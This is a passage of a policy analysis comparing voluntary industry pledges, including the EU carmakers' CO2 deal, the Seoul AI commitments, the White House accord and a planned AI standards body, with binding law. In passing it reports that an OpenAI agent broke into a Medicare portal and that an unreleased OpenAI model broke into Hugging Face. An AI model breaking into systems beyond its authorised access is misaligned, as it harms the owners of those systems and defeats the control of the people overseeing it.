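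- ACEA assumed that its promise was a "complete and sufficient substitute" for new regulation, as long as it kept its word.
- If the agreement hurt jobs or competitiveness, the two sides would make "any necessary adjustments".
- ACEA estimated that it would reach 165 to 170 grams in 2003, but added that this was not a commitment of any sort.

The Commission said it would consider a law if ACEA missed the 2003 range. ACEA reached that range in 2000, so the condition was useless as a trigger. A review of 1998 to 2003, summarised by the European Parliament, found that ACEA had met all its obligations but would have to make faster progress. The European Commission's *Progress report on implementation of the Community’s integrated approach* (2010) gives the yearly averages in grams per kilometre, adjusted for a change in the official test.

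| Year | European carmakers | Japanese carmakers | Korean carmakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 169.2 | 179.6 | 184.2 |
| 2001 | 167.0 | 176.6 | 185.5 |
| 2002 | 164.4 | 173.7 | 183.5 |
| 2003 | 162.5 | 172.0 | 178.7 |
| 2004 | 160.7 | 169.7 | 167.5 |
| 2005 | 160.0 | 166.2 | 166.6 |
| 2006 | 159.7 | 161.4 | 164.3 |
| 2007 | 157.0 | 159.5 | 161.1 |
| 2008 | 152.3 | 153.7 | 151.5 |
| 2009 | 145.1 | 142.6 | 141.8 |

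The European carmakers delivered nearly three quarters of the promised cut and missed their target by 12.3 grams. The Japanese and Korean companies came within 2.6 and 1.8 grams of theirs, partly because a recession changed what people bought.

Officials expected the European carmakers to miss their target years before they did. More than halfway through the agreement, an EU source told Just Auto that this was "pretty common knowledge within the commission, but it's politically incorrect to say it". The source expected the carmakers to reach 145 to 148 grams, but the actual figure was higher.

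Heavier cars were part of the trouble. The average new car gained 32 kilograms between 2004 and 2007, according to the European Commission's *Monitoring the CO2 emissions from new passenger cars in the EU* (2010). Because carmakers had promised an average for the cars they sold, it was up to them to allow for their customers' tastes, even if they could fairly say that customers wanted bigger cars.

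European carmakers made faster cuts after the Commission announced in February 2007 that it would propose a law. They cut 12.2 grams in the seven years after 2000 and almost as much, 11.9 grams, in the next two. *How Clean are Europe's Cars?* (2009), by the clean-transport campaign group T&E, attributes the fuel-saving models of 2008 to the coming regulation, record oil prices and new national car taxes. The recession also contributed, so the threat of law probably explains only part of the improvement.

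### What the law changed, and what the delay was worth

The EU adopted the law in April 2009. It set an average limit of 130 grams of CO2 per kilometre for new cars, phased in from 2012 and fully in force from 2015. Each manufacturer had its own target, based on the weight of its cars. The Commission had to publish every manufacturer's result each year, so the industry average no longer concealed a single company's poor performance.

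The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 443/2009* (2009) also charged manufacturers for missing their targets. Until 2018, a manufacturer had to pay €5 per car for the first gram over its target, €15 for the second, €25 for the third and €95 for each one after that. A company that sold a million cars and missed its target by 5 grams would owe €235 per car, or €235 million.

ACEA's members paid nothing for missing their 2008 target, but under the same formula they would have owed about €10.7 billion on the 11.5 million cars they sold that year.

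Emissions then fell quickly. The average for all new cars was 145.7 grams in 2009, before the small adjustment used in the table. It fell to 140.3 grams in 2010 (European Environment Agency) and 135.7 grams in 2011 (European Commission, 2012). By 2013 it was 127 grams, two years ahead of the legal deadline. climatechange.ie's *Commission welcomes early achievement of CO2 target for new cars* quotes the EU's climate commissioner, Connie Hedegaard, crediting the legislation.

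Hedegaard was praising her own side's law, and its early targets were easy. The law required 65 per cent of each company's cars to average no more than 130 grams in 2012, but the cleanest 65 per cent of cars sold in 2009 already averaged less than that. The figures also come from laboratory tests. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, found that emissions on the road exceeded the official figures by less than 10 per cent in 2001 and by about 40 per cent in 2015, so some of the improvement after 2009 appeared only in the tests. A penalty gives companies a reason to improve their measured results as well as their actual performance, much as Basel II did for banks.

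The industry probably gained at most about nine years without penalties. The later law took about five years to get from the Commission's announcement to the first year of penalties. If the Commission had proposed a law in early 1998 and it had taken equally long, penalties would have begun around 2003 instead of 2012. But European governments had refused a tax on car emissions in 1992 and again in 1995, and they might well have blocked or weakened a law too. Emissions also fell slowly during the years gained.

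The governments also missed their own goal, set in 1996, of an average of 120 grams by 2005, or 2010 at the latest. By 2010 the Commission thought the goal was unlikely to be met even by 2012, and suggested that a new target for 2020 should make up for the delay. The official average didn't fall below 120 grams until 2015.

The archives complicate the plausible charge of industry capture that environmental groups made at the time. Milor concludes that the Commission's industry department wanted a voluntary deal, chose the 140 grams and imposed it on reluctant companies, partly to keep the Commission's environment department and the European Parliament out of it. The industry lobbied hard and commissioned a study warning that a 120-gram limit would threaten 700,000 jobs. But the department had told carmakers from the start that it would reconsider 120 grams if they could show it was impossible.

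On Carpenter and Moss's test, the shift towards the industry's interest is clear, but officials acting for their own reasons caused a good part of it. The public archives are still closed, so the estimate of how much officials contributed could change.

### X leaves the disinformation code

Twitter's exit from the EU's disinformation code is a rare case of formal withdrawal. In early 2023, a few months after Elon Musk bought the company, Twitter was the only major platform that did not send the European Commission a complete report under the code. It left in May. Thierry Breton, the responsible commissioner, responded, "You can run but you can't hide" (The Irish Times, *Twitter withdraws from EU disinformation code, commissioner says*, 2023). He added that fighting disinformation would become a legal obligation under the Digital Services Act on 25 August (DW, *EU*, 2023).

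The Digital Services Act still applied to the company, now called X. The European Commission opened formal proceedings on 18 December 2023 and fined X €120 million on 5 December 2025 (Bellissens, 2026, *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*). One reason was that X's blue checkmarks misled users about which accounts were verified. The others concerned its register of adverts and researchers' access to its data.

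In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to fix its digital content violations, according to BSS's *EU accepts X's plan to fix digital content violations* (2026). X got six months to make its advertising more transparent and give researchers more data, according to TeleSíntese's *X, de Elon Musk, se curva à Lei de Serviços Digitais europeia* (2026).

X was fined for breaking the Act, and would have owed the same fine if it had stayed in the code. Its only penalty for leaving was some bad publicity. A company cannot gain much by leaving a voluntary code if a law imposes some of the same duties. The Act requires companies to give researchers data, for example, which signatories of the code had also promised to do.

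But the fine came two and a half years after the exit, and X is asking the EU's General Court to annul it. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reports that the US Justice Department applied in September to support X's case. All six members of the Frontier Model Forum are American, so they too might expect their government's help against a foreign fine.

### Has anyone been expelled?

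No company appears to have lost its place in either AI scheme. METR's list still included all twenty Seoul signatories in December 2025, even the six that had published nothing resembling a framework. Nobody, including METR, can remove a signatory, because the Seoul text contains no procedure for it. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining frontier model*, counted the same six Forum members in October 2026, so none has left.

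No signatory is known to have withdrawn from the Seoul commitments, but this is little reassurance, because announcing a withdrawal would attract far more attention than quietly doing nothing. Twitter was in a different position when it left the disinformation code, which required regular reports that made its failure to comply embarrassing. Formal exits may even be a sign that a regime's members have started to face real requirements.

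The carmakers made their 1998 promise collectively, so nobody could say which of them had broken it. AI companies are easier to shame in this respect. Each signed the Seoul commitments separately and is responsible for its own framework, so outsiders can identify the companies that have not published one.

### Companies that loosened their own promises

The leading developers have instead got out of commitments by revising their frameworks. Frameworks have to change as scientists learn more, and some revisions have made them stricter, but several have loosened them.

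For example, a clause in OpenAI's April 2025 framework lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without them. OpenAI reasoned that such a release would raise the risk to everyone and leave its own safeguards less able to reduce it. If anyone can already get help with a cyberattack from another company's model, OpenAI protects few people by refusing the same request.

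Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of OpenAI, told Fortune that the clause showed that none of the company's safety promises were fixed and that competition governed its decisions. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, noticed that the new framework no longer required safety tests of all the specially trained model versions the old one had covered, and that OpenAI had left this out of its summary of the changes.

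Marcus's criticism seems too strong for the clause as written, since to use it OpenAI would have had to confirm that the risk had really changed and publicly admit what it was doing. OpenAI is not known to have done so. Adler's complaint is harder to answer, because the main protection against a bad revision is that people can see it, and they are less likely to notice a loosened requirement if the summary omits it.

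Anthropic made a smaller change in May 2025. Its policy required strong protection against theft of model weights once a model reached a certain level of danger. About a week before first applying that level, Anthropic narrowed the requirement so that it no longer covered theft by some employees who already had access to the relevant systems. Anthropic disclosed the change and may have had good technical reasons for it, but the timing gives outsiders little reason to be impressed when the company meets the standard.

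Anthropic made the larger revision in February 2026. Since September 2023, it had promised to pause training more powerful models if it could not first put adequate safeguards in place. This was probably the best-known promise in any company's framework, and Anthropic dropped it as a firm commitment. The new version separated what Anthropic would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic also promised regular public reports on risk and a published plan for improving safety.

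Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped while others went ahead, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense when competitors were racing ahead. The company also thought that no single firm could achieve some of the safeguards required for very dangerous models.

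Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft, told *Time* that the change was more evidence that society was unprepared for catastrophic risks from AI. Painter approved of the plan for more public reporting, but worried that without firm tripwires, danger could build up gradually without ever setting off an alarm.

Both sides have a point. A lone pause might achieve little, and a promise that is too damaging to keep gives a company a reason to judge its models safer than they are. The new risk reports have also been useful, because METR based its critical reviews of October and November on them. But Anthropic already had rivals in 2023, so competition was no surprise, and a promise to pause was valuable only because it would apply when pausing required a sacrifice. Anthropic kept the promise while the sacrifice was small and withdrew it when the sacrifice grew, as research on self-regulation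 would predict of any company in its position.

In commitment IV of the Seoul text, signatories agree not to develop or deploy a model at all if they cannot keep its risks within their thresholds, and the text contains no exception for what rivals do. Anthropic, which is still a signatory, could argue that each company sets its own thresholds and may take competitors into account when it does so. The Seoul commitments have no court or regulator to rule on that argument, and nobody else seems responsible for doing so.

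### When a framework becomes a legal duty

Laws have begun to change the consequences of breaking or leaving a commitment. California's SB-53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, amended in March 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. In the EU, the AI Act has applied to the most capable general-purpose models since August 2025, and a code of practice gives companies a recognised way to comply. Australia announced its proposal on 10 November 2026, after OpenAI's agent broke into a Medicare portal.

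| | California | New York | European Union | Australia (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 | No date |
| Who must comply | Developers with revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | The same | Makers of models that pose systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations | Developers of the most advanced models |
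| Safety framework | Publish it and follow it | Publish it and follow it | Under the code, follow it and give it to the Commission | Publish it |
| Reporting of serious incidents | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | Within 72 hours | Under the code, within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | "Quickly", with no figure yet |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Not announced |

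The operations in the table are the calculations a computer performs while training a model. California's law also forbids materially false statements about a company's compliance with its framework and protects employees who report serious dangers.

The American fines are small. California's law covers only companies with revenue of at least $500 million, so its maximum fine of $1 million per violation is at most 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, the maximum would be $600 million in Europe and still $1 million in California. A lawsuit by the state's attorney general would also bring unwelcome publicity, which may worry a large developer more than the fine.

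California's law also leaves open the easiest way out of a commitment, which is to rewrite it. A company that releases a model its framework forbids can be fined. If it first rewrites the framework to allow the release, it only has to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The Seoul commitments already asked for roughly this, but California makes it a legal duty.

European law is stricter on this point, because the AI Act itself requires companies to assess and reduce serious risks. A company that weakened its framework too far could breach the Act even if it followed the new version.

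A company that refuses to sign the voluntary European code must still obey the law behind it. Meta declined to sign in July 2025, so it must show the Commission in some other way that it complies with the Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Mistral signed the code. It had apparently ignored the promise it made at Seoul, since it had published no framework by December 2025, but it will now find that promise much harder to ignore for any of its models that pose systemic risk.

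Australia's plan would go further in some ways. EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) lists the duties. Companies would have to:

- secure their models during development and use;
- manage serious risks;
- allow independent evaluations;
- report incidents quickly;
- publish their frameworks;
- keep up with standards as these change.

A new Australian regulator could impose "significant penalties". A government review of the Medicare incident also recommended criminal punishment for the worst breaches and an offence of "failure to prevent" harm for companies that do not take reasonable steps to stop their models from causing it. Business Standard's *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese accepted all the recommendations. They are not yet law, and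 the government has not said when it will introduce legislation.

Several signatories of the Seoul commitments remain largely beyond the reach of these laws. The two state laws exempt small companies from their main duties, no matter how dangerous the companies' models are. Zhipu and MiniMax each had revenue well below $100 million in 2024, although they have been growing fast. No Chinese company had signed the European code when the duties began. The AI Act applies to foreign companies that offer models in the EU, but a regulator would find it hard to collect a fine from a developer with no office there, or to recall a model that people have already downloaded. Congress could also override both state laws.

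### Did the promises prepare the law or delay it?

The carmakers' agreement gave the industry years without penalties, but it also left behind a system for measuring emissions, which the 2009 regulation explicitly built on. The regulation kept the idea of an average across a company's cars and added individual targets and fines. ACEA's 2001 voluntary agreement on pedestrian safety became a directive after only two years, so a long delay is not inevitable.

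There is a fairly strong case that voluntary promises led to law in AI. California's law is built around the safety framework, a practice that companies invented and the Seoul commitments spread. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, 16 months after the Seoul summit, whereas almost eleven years passed between the carmakers' promise and a law. Anthropic endorsed the bill partly because it would legally require what the leading companies already did.

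The endorsement may also show that companies accept a law more readily when it requires little beyond their existing practice. Their promises may then limit how strict the law becomes. In September 2024, four months after Seoul, Newsom vetoed a tougher bill, SB 1047. It would have required yearly outside audits and allowed fines for violations that caused serious harm. The fines could reach 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or $10 million if that computing power cost $100 million. The law that passed a year later requires no audits and sets much smaller fines.

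Newsom's veto of SB 1047 is weak evidence that the commitments delayed regulation, because he did not rely on the companies' promises. His main objection was that the bill singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them. The companies lobbied against the bill, but that does not show that the Seoul commitments helped to defeat it.

The European case is even clearer. EU governments gave the AI Act their final approval on 21 May 2024, the same day as the Seoul announcement, so the commitments can't have delayed the Act, although company frameworks did influence the code that came later.

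There is little evidence that the Seoul commitments delayed legislation, and some evidence that they gave legislators a starting point. Their effect on the strictness of the laws is harder to judge. Legislators who start from the companies' own documents will probably ask for less than those who start from the dangers, but they may also pass a law sooner.

The Seoul commitments get 1 out of 2 for the consequences of breaking or leaving them, because a signatory that changes its approach has to say so publicly and give reasons. In practice, this requirement has bound only the companies that published a framework. The Forum gets 0. A member that left would lose its rivals' warnings about jailbreaks and attacks, but the Forum's published criteria don't require it to explain why it left, and no outsider could penalise it. The carmakers' agreement would get a 1 and the regulation that replaced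 it a 2. California's law gets a 2 when a company breaks its framework but only a 1 when it rewrites the framework, which is how OpenAI and Anthropic have got out of commitments.

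## Applying the tests to the proposed replacements

If someone outside the company had to approve every change to a safety framework, OpenAI and Anthropic could not have loosened theirs on their own. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) already has that kind of power over American stockbrokers, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning an AI body modelled on it. AI companies have also signed new pledges in Washington and London since September 2026, and members of Congress have drafted three bills that would put a public regulator in charge.

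### How FINRA polices brokers

FINRA is a private body that brokers pay for, but its power comes from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency for financial markets. The SEC "essentially farms out oversight" to it, as Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) puts it. The arrangement has four main parts:

- Nearly every firm that sells securities to the American public has to join. About 3,300 firms belong.
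- FINRA writes the rules, but the SEC has to approve them, usually after inviting public comment.
- FINRA's examiners visit each firm every one to four years, depending on how risky it looks. They can demand documents and testimony, and FINRA can bar anyone who refuses.
- FINRA can fine, suspend or expel a firm. The firm can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court.

Expulsion is a serious threat because an expelled firm can no longer lawfully deal with the public. In a typical recent year, FINRA has imposed fines worth tens of millions of dollars, barred roughly 200 people from the industry and expelled a handful of firms. In 2021 it ordered the trading app Robinhood to pay a $57 million fine and about $12.6 million in compensation. The total, FINRA's largest penalty up to then, was about 7 per cent of the previous year's revenue at Robinhood's parent company, a far larger share than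 California can take from an AI developer for one violation. FINRA fined Robinhood another $26 million in 2025.

FINRA scores 2 out of 2 on all five tests, including governance, where industry bodies usually do worst. It gets full marks on governance because members of the public must outnumber industry representatives on its board and the SEC can overrule it. But *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, a Council on Foreign Relations article by three former officials and policy specialists, describes a worry about "composition drift", in which public members acquire conflicts of interest and the board's priorities shift as a result.

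FINRA's results are less impressive than its powers. The economists Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru studied American financial advisers between 2005 and 2015 and found that 7 per cent had a record of misconduct. Past offenders were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit misconduct. About half of the advisers who committed misconduct lost their jobs, but 44 per cent of those found another job in the industry within a year. FINRA had at least published the disciplinary records that made the study possible.

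FINRA can also miss a danger at the edge of its remit. Between 2003 and 2005, its predecessor heard from at least five sources that Allen Stanford's brokerage might be selling fraudulent certificates of deposit. Stanford's fraud lasted until 2009 and took in about $7 billion. An internal review later found that staff had held back partly because they doubted that certificates from a bank in Antigua counted as securities. An AI regulator that tested models only before release could miss dangers for a similar reason. The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 had not been released, so OpenAI would not yet have had to submit it for testing.

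### From Hassabis's proposal to a private body

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body for frontier AI on 14 July 2026. Companies would submit their models up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and deception. Taking part would be voluntary at first, but would become a condition of releasing a model in the United States once the process had proved effective. Independent technical experts would review the models, and the federal government would oversee the body. Hassabis wrote that the body would need a lot of money, probably most of it from industry, to attract "world-class technical talent" and pay for enough computing power, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

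The leaders of OpenAI, Microsoft and SpaceX praised the idea, partly for practical reasons. In June the government had imposed export controls that led Anthropic to temporarily disable two of its models. OpenAI had made significant changes to its Sol model at officials' request before releasing it. Both companies thought the government had overreacted. A regulator with a fixed procedure and a 30-day limit would have been easier for companies to work with, even if it was strict.

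The White House was already working on something similar. Claims Journal reported in July that the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had helped develop a plan for an AI regulator that would report to the SEC. Officials drafted an executive order, but it did not win enough support inside the administration. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, by 李, summarises a report by The Information, whose sources blamed the failure on public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government did more.

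So the three companies went ahead alone. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with the other two. Nine days later The Information reported that they hoped to launch a body by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight, and to call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. As 李 describes the plan, the Standards Authority would:

- support outside testing of models before release;
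- write rules on how developers report safety and security incidents;
- spell out how developers should carry out the voluntary promises they have already made;
- certify auditors.

The third item could give the Seoul commitments an agreed interpretation of phrases such as "as appropriate", which they have always lacked. The planners had not decided whether the Standards Authority should test models itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, already does some testing, but several planners doubted that it had the resources to keep up.

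The planners had discussed possible leaders, including Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, who ran President Biden's science office. Their candidates for scientific adviser included Beth Barnes, the head of METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation. Nobody had yet approached some of these people. The appointments would be credible, but the companies would still be choosing their own overseers. Barnes would face a further difficulty because METR reviews Anthropic's risk reports and might itself want certification from the Standards Authority.

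### What the plan takes from FINRA

The companies have borrowed FINRA's name recognition and much of its list of functions. Hassabis's proposal included most of what makes brokers obey FINRA, at least as a later stage, but the September plan omits it or leaves it undecided.

| Feature | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal, July | Standards Authority, as reported in September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory | Voluntary, later a condition of release in the United States | Undecided |
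| Government supervision | The SEC | The federal government | None |
| Who runs it | A board with more public than industry members | Independent technical experts would review models | Undecided, though the companies are discussing candidates |
| Who approves the rules | The SEC | Unclear, though government agencies would help design the tests | Nobody outside the body |
| Inspection | FINRA's own examiners | Tests before release | Support for outside testers, and perhaps its own tests |
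| Penalties | Fines, suspension and expulsion | Eventually, no release in the United States | Not set out |

Government supervision affects most of the other rows. A private association can expel a member, but an AI developer expelled from the Standards Authority could still sell its models. Compulsory membership needs a law, as does a right to inspect a company without its consent.

Supervision also protects the regulator. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA probably could not expel Alpine Securities before the SEC could review the decision. SEC review slows FINRA down, but it also gives an expulsion more authority. The Standards Authority would have no public agency backing its decisions, and rivals it punished could sue it under antitrust law, so its lawyers would probably advise mild penalties.

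Under current plans, the Standards Authority scores 0 for who governs it and 0 for the consequences of leaving. The other three grades depend on decisions the companies have not announced. It could score 2 for thresholds if its members shared a threshold that Google, for example, could not change by itself. Rival companies count as outsiders when they have real power over a member, and a shared threshold of this kind would be a large improvement on Seoul. It could also score 2 for checking if its testers chose what to examine and could publish the results.

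The Council on Foreign Relations article suggests a way to reduce the conflict of interest while still using the industry's money. Companies would pay only for shared testing equipment, and money from outside the industry would pay for deciding what "safe" and "tested" mean. The article compares companies that fund their own evaluators to the banks that paid for credit ratings before the 2008 crisis. It also describes a problem that FINRA never had, because an organisation with early access to every leading model would be a very attractive target for spies. That is a good argument for government involvement, at least in the organisation's security.

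### The White House accord

Five days after The Information's report, the companies and the president agreed on a much lighter document, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. It is dated 29 September 2026 and was signed by Donald Trump and leaders from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. All six companies had already signed the Seoul commitments, though Nvidia joined only in February 2025 and xAI signed before SpaceX owned it. Microsoft and Amazon attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to Stan (2026) in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*.

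Each signatory agreed to adopt internal controls on its models' abilities and behaviour, give enough authority to the staff responsible, have an independent external auditor assess whether the controls work, and set up a board committee to read the auditors' reports. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, quote a line that allows for later legislation: "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations".

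Trump called the accord "morally binding". Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, noted that nobody had announced any means of enforcing it. Trump argued for self-policing on the grounds that frontier models are so complex that outsiders would struggle to inspect them. AISI has since shown otherwise by designing a network and testing two of OpenAI's best models on it.

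In December the government and the companies added dates, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| What each company has agreed to do | By when |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Make public a plan, with dates, for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
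| Adopt minimum in-house standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene independent board members to check compliance | 31 January 2027 |

These dates are an improvement on Seoul, where the only deadline passed in February 2025 and nobody set another. The government's AI task force, which agreed the dates with the companies, is also responsible for following up. Its chairman, Jay Clayton, knows how a delegated regulator works because he used to run the SEC.

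The content is weaker. Auditors have no deadline to finish, and none of the five items requires a company to publish what they find. A company must hire its auditor a month before it needs to have any standards in place. It also writes those standards itself, so an auditor could truthfully report that a company meets its own minimum, however low. The chemical industry's audits had much the same weakness because they examined management systems rather than emissions.

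The choice of auditor matters too. The American Chemistry Council approved the firms that audited its members, but nobody has said who may audit an AI company under the accord. Two executives of firms that sell audits have criticised this omission. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, called it a "giant loophole" and asked who would audit the auditors. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argued that careful auditors need protection from cheaper and sloppier competitors. Both executives would gain from rules that favoured established firms, but the problem they describe is familiar. If companies can choose their own auditors, an auditor who asks awkward questions will lose business.

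The internal team may be no better protected. Duball cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI ignored security concerns its staff had raised months before the Hugging Face break-in. Those staff saw the danger but could not make executives wait, and under the accord the executives decide how much authority the new team gets.

The accord gets 1 for who governs, because a government task force negotiated the dates. It gets 0 for both thresholds and reporting. It deserves between 0 and 1 for checking, since an auditor the company can dismiss is not fully an outsider. Leaving carries no formal penalty, but in practice the government could make things difficult for a company that left, as Anthropic found in June when it lost the use of two models. A penalty that depends on officials' discretion is a poor way to enforce a safety promise, because they could use it for other purposes or not at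 all.

### Did Meta write the rules?

The accord is the strongest candidate for capture among all these pledges. Zuckerberg had opposed the plan for a public-private regulator. According to reports that Stan summarised, he then suggested the accord at a White House dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping, and drafted it. If the reports are right, he wrote the milder replacement for a scheme he had helped stop.

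The accord seems to meet much of Carpenter and Moss's test. The public would arguably be safer if someone independent tested dangerous models before release. Policy moved away from independent testing when auditors hired by the companies replaced a regulator under the SEC. At least part of the industry intended that change. Critics can show much less about the drafting of the Seoul text.

The evidence doesn't establish how much of the result Zuckerberg and Huang caused. Trump had dismissed warnings about AI as "hoaxes" and opposed federal legislation on it, so he might have rejected the regulator without hearing from either of them. The industry was also divided. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic wanted more government involvement than they got, but still signed the accord. The account of the failed order rests on anonymous sources, some of whom may have been on the losing side. Settling the question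 would require the draft order and a record of who objected to what. Zuckerberg said the accord "is a start", and Seoul's supporters said the same of the commitments made there.

### The Dumfries House Principles

King Charles III brought AI leaders together at Dumfries House in Scotland in September. The Ditchley Foundation, a British body that organises private discussions on international affairs, ran the talks that followed, and the result came out at Buckingham Palace on 4 December. Ditchley's announcement (2026) lists participants from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon, along with people from government, universities and charities.

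It is not quite clear who has promised what. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, cites the BBC for a list of signatories that includes Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft. In its announcement, Ditchley mentions only people who contributed. A company could later claim that it had welcomed the principles without agreeing to be held to them.

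Most of the ten proposed replacements are hard to disagree with. "Prudence at the frontier is common sense" is closest in subject to the Seoul commitments. But nobody could ever prove that a company had been imprudent, whereas outsiders might detect it if a company broke its Seoul promise to halt.

The principles are more specific on subjects that Seoul left out. Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) explains that each comes with practical implications. One is that people should be able to appeal to a human when AI helps make the most consequential decisions about their health, education or treatment by the courts. Others concern the manipulation of children and the effects of data centres on the places that host them. The Seoul text deals with catastrophes, which most people are less likely to face than trouble with a hospital's software.

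No body will check whether companies follow the principles, and nothing happens if they don't. Ditchley states that the aim is "not to prescribe a regulatory system". The computer scientist Stuart Russell welcomed the text but told the BBC that companies could not go on acting as though they alone decided what happens. The principles score 1 on who governs, because people from outside the industry helped write them, and 0 on every other test.

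| | Seoul commitments, 2024 | White House accord, 2026 | Dumfries House Principles, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who agreed | Twenty companies based in six countries | Six American companies and the president | Several large American companies, with no clear list |
| Who sets thresholds | Each company | Each company writes minimum standards for its controls, with no threshold for danger reported | Nobody |
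| Who checks | Nobody has to | An auditor whom the company hires | Nobody |
| What the company makes public | A safety framework, and reasons for changing its approach | A plan for technical controls | Nothing |
| What follows a breach | Nothing | Nothing specified | Nothing |
| What it adds to Seoul | | An auditor, a board committee and dates | Appeals to a human, children, work, education and the environment |

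The accord contains no reported equivalent of the Seoul promise to halt, and nothing about publishing a framework, so a company that kept only the accord's promises would drop both. Nobody has announced that the accord replaces the Seoul commitments, so for now they all stand. But the European carmakers showed that a new promise can make people forget an old one that has not yet been kept. The fourteen Seoul signatories outside the accord have no new deadlines.

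### A cartel, or a club without teeth?

Critics make two opposite complaints about the Standards Authority. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the big American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He does not object to guardrails, but asks who writes them, who has a say and "whose interests the rules are protecting". Others expect the body to do very little. 李 reports that a person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum doubted whether such bodies solve anything, because companies and politicians sometimes set one up to have an answer to public worry.

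Gomez competes with the three companies, and Cohere's safety framework came last of the twelve that Stelling and colleagues scored, but his fear has a precedent. In the mid-1960s a small firm called Hydrolevel entered the market with a new safety device for boilers, and in 1971 it won an important customer from its main competitor. A vice-president of that competitor sat on the committee that interpreted the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' boiler code. He helped arrange an official letter suggesting that the new device did not comply, and his company's salesmen showed the letter to customers. In 1982 the Supreme Court held the society liable under antitrust law. The code had made boilers much safer, but a competitor needed only a little influence over the committee's interpretation to use it against a rival.

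Developers who release their models' weights for anyone to download have more to fear than Cohere does. Suppose a standard required a company to monitor how customers use a model, block those who misuse it and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. Google can do all of that, but an open-weight developer can't do any of it once people have the files, so the standard would amount to a ban. Safety is a serious reason to be stricter with a model that nobody can recall, but the standard could instead specify a result, such as the minimum effort an attacker should need to get dangerous help from the model. Open-weight developers could then try to meet it, though some might justifiably fail.

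As planned, the Standards Authority would not shut these developers out. Its sponsors expect its first round of assessments to leave out Meta and many open-weight developers, who would come in later only if their models were capable enough. That answers the cartel charge for now but strengthens the other charge, because a model from a company that had not joined could be just as dangerous.

The two complaints also apply at different stages. While membership is voluntary and there are no penalties, the likely problem is weakness, and research on self-regulation would predict that the least careful developers stay out or join for show. Entry-barrier capture becomes a risk if Congress, or a large customer such as a bank, later makes the body's certificate compulsory, because by then the founders would have spent years deciding what it takes to get one. Hassabis's proposal follows this order,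 from voluntary to compulsory. Smaller developers would therefore need a say from the beginning, when the least seems to be at stake. FINRA reserves some board seats for small firms, but its membership has still fallen from about 5,000 firms in 2007, partly because of mergers and compliance costs.

For now, weak enforcement is a bigger danger than a cartel. Nearly every voluntary scheme considered so far has been weakly enforced, while the concern about a cartel rests on a forecast about a law that does not exist.

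### What the companies ask Congress for

The companies also say they want binding rules. Hassabis's proposal would end in a binding rule. Sam Altman told the UN Security Council in September that frontier AI needed national and international standards, and he and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published another call for standards around the start of December.

Anthropic has made the most detailed proposals, and has asked for different things in different places. In October Politico published a confidential bill the company had been circulating in Congress. The bill would not have required outside evaluators to hold a licence, would have let the government block a model only by persuading a court that a catastrophe was imminent, and would have overridden some state laws. Safety advocates thought it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic conceded that the wording on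 state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

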